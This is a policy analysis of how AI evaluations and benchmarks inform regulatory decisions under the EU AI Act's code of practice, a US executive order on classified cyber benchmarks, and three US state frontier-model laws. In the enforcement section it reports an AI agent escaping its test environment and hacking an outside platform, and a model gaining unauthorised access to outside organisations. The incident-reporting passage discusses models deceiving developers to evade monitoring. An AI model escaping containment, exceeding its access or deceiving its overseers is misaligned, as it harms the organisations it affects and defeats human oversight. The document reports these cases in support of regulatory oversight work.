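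The choice of method can also change the outcome. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out as much of the model's ability as possible, and at least as much as likely misusers could. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this requirement. One practice it records is "pass@5" scoring in CBRN tests, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 20 per cent of independent attempts at a task, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing under pass@5. If a provider's tier starts at 50 per cent, the model would reach it under pass@5 but not under single-attempt scoring.

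The code's wording poses another difficulty for a qualified evaluation. Measure 3.2 requires at least the state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research "that goes beyond best practice". The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as the best. If every provider adopted an evaluation because the Commission had qualified it, the evaluation would become best practice and, on a literal reading, would no longer satisfy Measure 3.2.

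The AI Office could solve this with guidance, since recital (i) requires readers to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance the Office issues. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for another part of the code, but the Commission does not appear to have published anything similar on which evaluations are acceptable.

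### Comparison with a model already judged safe

Appendix 2.2 of the code already makes one decision depend on benchmark scores. It lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error".

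A provider that meets these conditions may skip external testing for that risk and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model to study it after release. This is a good place for a qualified evaluation because the decision and its consequences are definite. But the code specifies neither the benchmarks nor the margin.

The chance of passing depends heavily on the margin. Suppose a provider runs five benchmarks and the reference model would get 60 per cent of such questions right in the long run. The table shows how often a new model would pass on all five if it were equally capable, and if it were five percentage points better on each, assuming all the results are independent.

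| Questions per benchmark | Tolerance | Equal models that pass | Better models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 4% | Under 1% |
| 200 | 10 points | 91% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 88% | Under 1% |

With short benchmarks, the provider either fails nearly every model that is equal to the reference or passes almost half of the better ones. Longer benchmarks solve this problem, so a qualification would have to set the number of questions as well as the tolerance. The code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. If providers created that margin by requiring the new model to score lower than the reference, even fewer equal models would pass.

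The choice of reference model is also a weak point. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or if it is newer but its provider has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has received the report. In both cases the provider must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the reference model may be one that only its own provider has judged safe.

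Providers may disregard minor increases in capability, and Appendix 2 does not expressly stop one similar model from becoming the reference for the next. Small increases could therefore add up over several releases. A faulty test is more dangerous here than in most settings, because a low score helps the provider's case. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would have looked safer than it was because it ran out of tokens before answering.

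### Qualified testers without qualified tests

Models without this exemption need external testing under Appendix 3.5. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience running model evaluations and adequate information security. They must be independent of the provider in finances, operations and management. The provider must give them suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

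A provider that searches early and finds no suitable evaluator may proceed without one, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days.

Appendix 3.4 lists typical credentials for members of a testing team, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, but the code has no comparable list for tests. Two qualified teams could therefore test the same model with different methods and reach opposite conclusions, and the AI Office would have no agreed way to choose between them.

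### An instrument for the Commission

The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do this to check compliance when the information it requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

In July, the European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It may also have the provider switch off logging. This would help keep a reusable test secret, because a provider that recorded the questions could train its next model on them. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with providers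 over at least the previous 12 months. Providers may object to an expert's appointment. The regulation's chapter on evaluations does not prescribe test methods.

An evaluation can be a legal precondition for action by the European Commission. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request measures that bring a provider into line with the more general duties in Articles 53 and 54, but the wording of this power does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

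The Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The legal text requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if an infringement seems likely on first examination.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. The provider can respond before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine afterwards. A company fighting a large fine would probably challenge the test used as evidence against it. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it had qualified the test before the dispute began, because the company could not then argue that officials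 had picked a method to suit their case.

The Commission would also need a rule for comparing its result with the provider's. Suppose a provider reports that its model completed 20 of 50 hacking tasks, but the model completes 28 when the AI Office tests it. If the runs are independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A larger gap might mean that the provider had not tried hard enough to elicit the model's ability, or only that the AI Office had used a newer tool.

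A suitable context of use would be narrow. For example, the AI Office could test the cyberattack skills of the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, to decide whether the provider had understated those skills. A score much higher than the provider reported would count against the assessment. A similar score would not show that the provider had set sensible risk tiers or that its safeguards worked.

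### Presumption of conformity

EU law has a mechanism that resembles qualification. The Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, a set of technical specifications for meeting a law's requirements. If the Commission finds the standard satisfactory, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the law then presumes that anyone who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) extends the presumption to the duties on general-purpose models.

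A harmonised standard could contain a full test protocol that every provider could use without having to justify it, much as drug companies can with a qualified tool. The code of practice offers less protection. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although the Commission must consider commitments made under it when setting a fine.

The two procedures treat evidence differently. The FDA reviews data on whether a tool works and has to publish the submission. Expert committees write the standards, and the Commission mainly checks whether they match the law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned how open this process is, because the committee writing the AI standards does not make its minutes public.

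No harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to be close. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to speed up their AI standards to have them available by the end of 2026, but the current work covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models to try out the code of practice first.

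The Commission could also write "common specifications" itself, which would carry the same presumption. But *Article 41* of the AI Act allows this only after the Commission has requested a harmonised standard and the request has failed, for example because the standards bodies refused it or missed the deadline. The Commission is putting off that request, which also delays the point at which it could use this fallback.

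### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, and asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions on Article 55. A provider can be fined just for refusing to answer, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

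In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the office found them insufficient. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

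In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation, requested measures under Article 93 or fined a provider under Article 101.

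So far, the AI Office has judged providers mainly by their own documents. Uuk summarises an open letter from The Future Society, two other civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They object that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including compute use and evaluation results.

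### Whether to leave the methods open

There are good reasons not to prescribe tests. Samwald and colleagues describe the choice of effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and want the code to reward providers who find better ones. A fixed test can become too easy within months, and developers may train their models to pass it. Before the code existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that precise standards are hard to write for such a new and complex technology. To address these problems, the code requires open-ended testing alongside any planned evaluations, so that testers also look for behaviour nobody anticipated.

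But open methods let a provider choose the tests, the tiers, the safety margin and often the reference model, and then decide whether its own model passes. Measure 10.1 requires the provider to record why it relied on a particular method, and the AI Office can ask to see that record. The record helps officials spot a weak justification, but it does not help them compare two companies that used different tests for the same risk.

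The drafters did not expect the code to be enough. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they asked the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the science develops and said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. With so few companies, officials could examine every test individually. Qualification would therefore save them less work than it saves drug regulators, and its main benefit would be comparable results.

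Making qualification optional would preserve most of the code's flexibility. The AI Office could accept one evaluation for one risk, let providers justify alternatives, and still require open-ended testing from everyone. It would also need a way to withdraw its acceptance. It could adapt the grounds in Measure 7.6, under which providers should update their reports when new developments materially undermine the external validity of their evaluations or materially improve on the methods they used.

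## Designating a covered frontier model under US Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to measure the hacking and other cyber skills of AI models and label those above a threshold "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government early access to these models. The designation depends on an evaluation and a score, both of which the government keeps secret, whereas the EU's rules on systemic-risk models specify neither. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

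### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework for working with developers. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals intelligence agency, and Homeland Security through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

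Under section 3(a), the agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting officials from the White House, CISA and the Defense Department. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley presumes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) that "maintain" is there so that the benchmark can change as frontier models advance.

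Section 3(b) describes the framework, which is voluntary and has three parts:

1. **Asking.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
2. **Giving access.** If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. **Choosing partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

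The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public release. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage can last.

Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws, such as export controls. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on the order itself to challenge a designation.

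### The six questions

| Question | Designating a covered frontier model |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| What quantity is measured? | Advanced cyber capabilities, on a classified benchmark |
| What result changes the decision? | Reaching a classified threshold |
| What follows for the developer? | An invitation to give the government up to 30 days' access and to agree on trusted partners |
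| What does each kind of error cost? | A miss costs defenders their head start; a false alarm brings a review, and perhaps a delay, for a model that did not need it |
| Does the evaluation settle the matter? | Apparently yes, as the order mentions no other criterion |

Few other decisions about frontier models are so clearly defined, but who designates a model is less certain than it looks. The words "such a determination" follow a clause about setting the threshold. Read literally, the order has the Director set the threshold but leaves open who compares each model with it. Cooley reads the sentence as giving the Director the designations too, and most other commentators appear to agree.

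The label can also guide the choice of defensive tools. Section 2 directs Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and similar bodies obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A hospital looking for such a tool would read a high score as a recommendation, and if the score overstated the model's capabilities, the hospital could get a weaker tool than it expected. A drug regulator would treat this as a separate context of use and ask for separate evidence.

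### The framework of August 2026

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Observers had expected the framework to be published because the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. The official replied that the government does not have to publish everything that is unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as one of the things still unknown.

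*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the framework covers proprietary models with state-of-the-art cyber skills and excludes open models, which anyone can download. The White House also reportedly accepted the companies' request to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a model) during development without government interference. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say in late August which companies were taking part.

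Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The lawsuit also seeks the names of participating companies and the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

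On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, citing national security and commercial confidentiality among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of those records, which shows that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 of the records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to "a covered model".

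The index does not name any model or company, and the government does not appear to have published a list of covered models by early December. The messages do indicate that officials have treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which it limited to a preview for trusted partners at the government's request. GPT-5.6 may therefore be one of the covered models, but the dates alone do not prove it. The administration cleared the model for general release around 8 July, about three weeks before the date on the framework.

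On 29 September the White House also unveiled a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with industry, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### What the designation lacks as a qualification

Nobody outside the process can check whether the NSA has good evidence that its benchmark works. The order does not require the agencies to show that a high score predicts success at real hacking. They could test this by having experienced operators use each model against realistic networks and comparing the results with the benchmark scores. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have and which organisations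 should do the technical work. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually does when federal agencies set standards.

There is no published context of use either. Even the quantity measured is uncertain, because the order refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities", which could include both attack and defence, while *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as measuring offensive ability. A context of use would also have to specify whether testers switch off the model's safeguards, which tools they give it and how many attempts it gets. It would need a rule for unfinished models, because a model that scores below the threshold may exceed it after another month of training. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the criteria.

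Finally, nobody outside the process can rely on the result. Unlike a drug company with a qualified tool, a developer cannot run the NSA's benchmark itself, and neither can a state regulator or the EU's AI Office. Campus Technology points out that customers won't know which tests a model took, what counted as a pass or how it compares with other models. They also can't infer much from the absence of a designation, because the model may have scored below the threshold or its developer may never have submitted it.

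### How much has to stay secret

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A developer could train its model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the score would no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar targets. Realistic hacking tasks may also depend on flaws in software that people still use, so publishing them could help attackers. Campus Technology says attackers could also use detailed benchmarks to guide improvements to their own systems.

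Whether to disclose the exact threshold is harder to decide. Developers who knew it could plan for the review, but a developer that wanted to avoid review could submit a version that scored just below the threshold.

These reasons do not apply to everything the government has withheld. The government could publish the kinds of skill the benchmark covers, the number of tasks, the version of the model that testers use and how often the benchmark was wrong in validation. None of this would help anyone train a model to pass. The FDA can already do something similar with tools for developing medical countermeasures. Five Democratic senators proposed much the same in a letter of 3 August, which requested an unclassified explanation of how the government will categorize models, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked whether independent experts would take part and how developers could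 appeal.

Classification does not fully protect the tasks. If the NSA tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer could record the tasks unless the agency can have logging switched off, as the European Commission can. The framework may provide for this, because the order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. DeepSeek-R1's misleading score in the Joint Research Centre study was easy to explain once somebody looked at why the model failed. With a classified benchmark, only a few officials and contractors can check this, and they may be the people who built the test.

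### A proposal for outside assessors

This is the main objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). On its reading, the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether each model meets it. The article argues that without outside validation, nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch errors. Drug regulators avoid the worst of this problem because a company or consortium usually develops the tool and the FDA or EMA judges the evidence for it.

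The article proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are research organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. They do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the label. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services.

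This would solve the secrecy problem better than publication would, because the assessors could examine the classified tasks themselves. But they would not be fully independent. The article recommends these centres partly because they already work for the agencies that run the benchmarking. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already has contracts with them. It would be harder for them to tell an important client that its benchmark was unsuitable than to find a technical fault, which they would be well placed to do. Assessors that answered to another department, or to Congress, would be more independent.

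The Federation of American Scientists concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources. That matters if the assessor has to review every model, since the government has at most 30 days with each. If the assessor instead reviewed each new version of the benchmark once, it could finish before any developer submitted a model. This would also be closer to qualification, which judges the tool and leaves individual results to the people who use it.

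The order sets no criteria for the trusted partners. The article's second proposal is that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria based on what each organisation does. NIST's AI centre tests models separately, but the order gives NIST only a consulting role.

### What the two errors cost

If a designation leads only to early access, its threshold can be low. Let p be the probability that a model truly has the dangerous cyber skills, given its score. As before, M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of pM, and designating it costs (1 − p)F. Designation is the better choice when

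p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should designate any model with more than about a 2 per cent chance of having the skills. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

M includes only the harm that early access would have prevented, not all the harm a model might do, so it is smaller than it may seem. With a few weeks' notice, the government and its partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers get it. After a miss, attackers and defenders get the model at the same time. The developer's own safeguards apply in both cases, and the order gives the government no power to stop the release.

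F also looks small in theory, because the review lasts at most 30 days and can overlap with work the developer has to do before launch anyway. However, the developer must entrust an unreleased product to a government agency, which Ropes & Gray considers a significant risk to intellectual property.

In practice, F may be much larger. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and suggests it may have been a preview of how the order would work. According to the Center for American Progress, the measure forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public access and implicitly threatened other companies. Two weeks later OpenAI, which said it had originally planned an open launch of GPT-5.6,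 agreed to hold it back and waited about 12 days for clearance. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, although it accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals.

None of this happened under the finished framework, so it does not show what a designation leads to now. But if officials use the benchmark to decide whether a company may launch a product, the company could lose weeks of sales in a fast-moving market to a false alarm, and a threshold chosen for early access would be too low. Evidence that the benchmark is good enough to trigger a 30-day review would not show that it is good enough to delay a launch, so a qualification should cover only triggering the review.

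A qualified benchmark would also do nothing about the largest source of misses, which is models that are never tested. The Congressional Research Service notes that coverage may have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Suppose that 100 models have the dangerous skills, developers submit 80 of them, and the benchmark catches 95 per cent of those. The government would designate 76 models and miss 24. Twenty of the 24 would be untested models, including any open models that the framework excludes, so even a perfect benchmark would catch only the other four.

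## Checking developers' compliance under the California, New York and Illinois laws

The federal testing framework is voluntary, but three US states have laws that impose duties on companies that build frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois law's framework and audit duties start a year later.

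The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an outside audit. Each makes the largest developers write, publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. Officials can check whether the developer did what it promised and told the truth about its models. A qualified evaluation could help with some of these checks, but none of the laws makes a model's release depend on a test result.

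A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
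|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

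### Who has to comply

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

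The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as well as the original training run. A model whose original run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations comes under the laws if its developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations for further training.

Evaluation results do not affect which models the state laws cover. DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4o in the Joint Research Centre study, but it was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute needed for the laws to apply. A far more dangerous model trained with as little compute would also fall outside them.

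New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company also pays a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

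### How New York dropped its release ban

New York nearly had a much stricter law. The version that legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a CBRN weapon or through certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Developers had to describe in detail how they would test for this risk. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also seek an injunction.

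The bill did not specify a test or a score, so a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Even so, a dispute over whether a company could release its model would have depended heavily on evaluation results. Both sides would have benefited from a test whose validity was already settled.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the bill in December 2025. Her proposed edits replaced the entire bill with text close to California's, according to The American Prospect. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been pressing for a law more like SB 53. Hochul signed the original bill that December, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

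The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed contains no yearly independent audit, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) states that the amendments also removed one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the audit in the bill as first introduced. California's legislators likewise dropped audits planned from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, although the state's own expert group had recommended third-party audits.

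The New York law also lost a less conspicuous clause, which would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. None of the three current laws has an equivalent requirement, so if an official doubts a company's result, it may be impossible for anyone to reproduce the test.

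### Checking what a developer did and what it said

The table applies the six questions to three decisions under these laws. The third exists only in Illinois.

| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Were its public statements false? | What does the auditor conclude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The attorney general decides whether to sue, then a court rules | The same | A third party that the developer hires |
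| What quantity is measured? | The developer's conduct against its own commitments | Its statements against the real risk and what it had reason to believe | Compliance with section 10 of the Act |
| What result changes the decision? | A commitment that it did not keep | Evidence that a material statement was false or misleading | A material deviation |
| What follows for the developer? | A civil penalty | A civil penalty | A published finding, perhaps followed by a lawsuit |
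| What does each kind of error cost? | A miss leaves a broken commitment unpunished; a false alarm brings a needless lawsuit | A miss leaves the public misinformed; a false alarm penalises an honest statement | A miss clears a developer that broke the rules; a false alarm publicly faults one that kept them |
| Does the evaluation settle the matter? | Rarely, because records matter more | No, because good faith and reasonableness also count | No, it is one part of the evidence |

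An attorney general who suspects that a company ignored its framework will mostly need records. If the company promised to test every model for hacking skills before release, its logs should show whether it did. An evaluation is useful when the commitment depends on a fact about the model. Frameworks have to describe the developer's capability thresholds and how the developer applies safeguards based on its assessments. If a developer judged that a model was below a threshold and left off the safeguards, a qualified test could help show whether that judgment was right.

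A qualified evaluation could also become binding through a developer's framework. Each framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer that adopted a qualified evaluation to meet this requirement would then have to run it, and the state could seek a penalty if it did not. But the developer could later remove the evaluation, because it can make material changes to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

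Test results matter more under the rule on public statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but a statement made in good faith does not violate the rule if it was reasonable under the circumstances. If a company announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, and a qualified evaluation later showed otherwise, the result would be evidence that the statement was false. If the company had run the same evaluation beforehand and the model had passed, the company could argue that its statement was reasonable, even though it was wrong. Qualification would therefore make an evaluation's failure to detect a dangerous capability more serious, because a developer that relied on the faulty test might escape liability.

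Incident reporting offers less scope for qualified evaluations. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control, which developers can recognise without a benchmark. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but on a literal reading, deception during a test of something else, such as coding skill, would still count.

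Repeating the scenario could show whether the model behaves this way often or did so only once. But in New York and Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so such an evaluation would have to produce a result within about two days to be of much use.

### How the Illinois audit works

From 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from transparency to verification.

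**Who may audit.** The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The Act does not create a licence for auditors, so in practice the developer chooses the auditor and decides whether it is competent.

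The audit covers section 10, which requires the developer to follow the framework, publish a transparency report for each new model and submit summaries of internal-use risks to the state. Section 10 also bans false statements, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer described its models' risks truthfully, and documents alone may not be enough to establish that. Incident reports fall under another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether they were on time.

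The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not state whether "materials" include the model. An auditor could argue that it has to run a model to check claims about it, and a reluctant developer could offer test reports instead.

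The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's method and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can request access to the report, subject to the developer's permitted redactions.

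**Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to have an audit performed, and up to $3 million for a later violation. An unfavourable audit carries no penalty itself, though it may prompt a lawsuit over the violations it describes. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 per cent. Developers may therefore worry more about published findings than about the penalty, and a wrong finding could do them serious harm.

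### A draft context of use for the auditor

The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and does not prevent them from relying on a qualified evaluation. Such an evaluation could help when a developer has concluded that a model is below one of its thresholds and the auditor has to decide whether to accept that conclusion. Without an agreed test, the auditor must either trust the developer's own test or choose another and defend that choice to the client. Auditors judge only compliance, so they could not use the evaluation to decide whether a framework is strict enough.

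The definition of catastrophic risk suggests what to measure. It refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, so the natural comparison is with human experts. This is a steadier standard than the EU's, which moves whenever a better model appears. For biological weapons, a context of use might read:

- **What it measures:** how well a model helps with practical laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons, scored against the work of human specialists.
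- **Which models:** frontier models that a large developer released during the audit year, tested with safeguards switched off.
- **Which decision:** whether the auditor accepts the developer's finding that a model was below the biological threshold in its framework.
- **What result counts:** a score at or above the specialists' level, if the framework's threshold is no higher than that. The auditor then investigates before reporting a deviation.
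- **Who runs it:** the developer, under a fixed procedure, with the auditor observing or checking complete records.
- **What it may not be used for:** showing that the framework is adequate, that safeguards work or that the model is safe in other respects.

The reference standard would have to come from outside the test. Researchers could run supervised trials with harmless organisms to see whether models with expert-level scores enable people to do expert-level work. Agreement with an answer key would not be enough, since a person may receive correct instructions and still fail in the lab.

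The auditor has to investigate high scores because most of them may be false alarms. Suppose developers place 100 models below the threshold and five of them belong above it. An evaluation that classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly would flag, on average, 4.5 of those five and 9.5 of the other 95. An auditor that reported every flag as a deviation would therefore be wrong in about two-thirds of cases.

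A low score would be more informative. About 0.6 per cent of the models that were not flagged would belong above the threshold, compared with 5 per cent of all models. With these figures, the evaluation is better at confirming a developer's conclusion than at overturning it. This assumes that the developer has not trained the model on the test or elicited less than its full ability, so the auditor needs to observe the run or inspect its records.

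Another problem is that audits are yearly, so a developer may have replaced a model several times before the auditor arrives, and the Act does not require it to keep old versions. Checking a record of the qualified evaluation made at release would be more practical than running a new test. The qualification could specify what that record must contain, which would partly make up for New York dropping the clause on repeatable tests.

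### Reviewing California's definition of a frontier model

By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who the state's law covers. The Legislature then decides whether to change the law. According to the committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the coverage directly.

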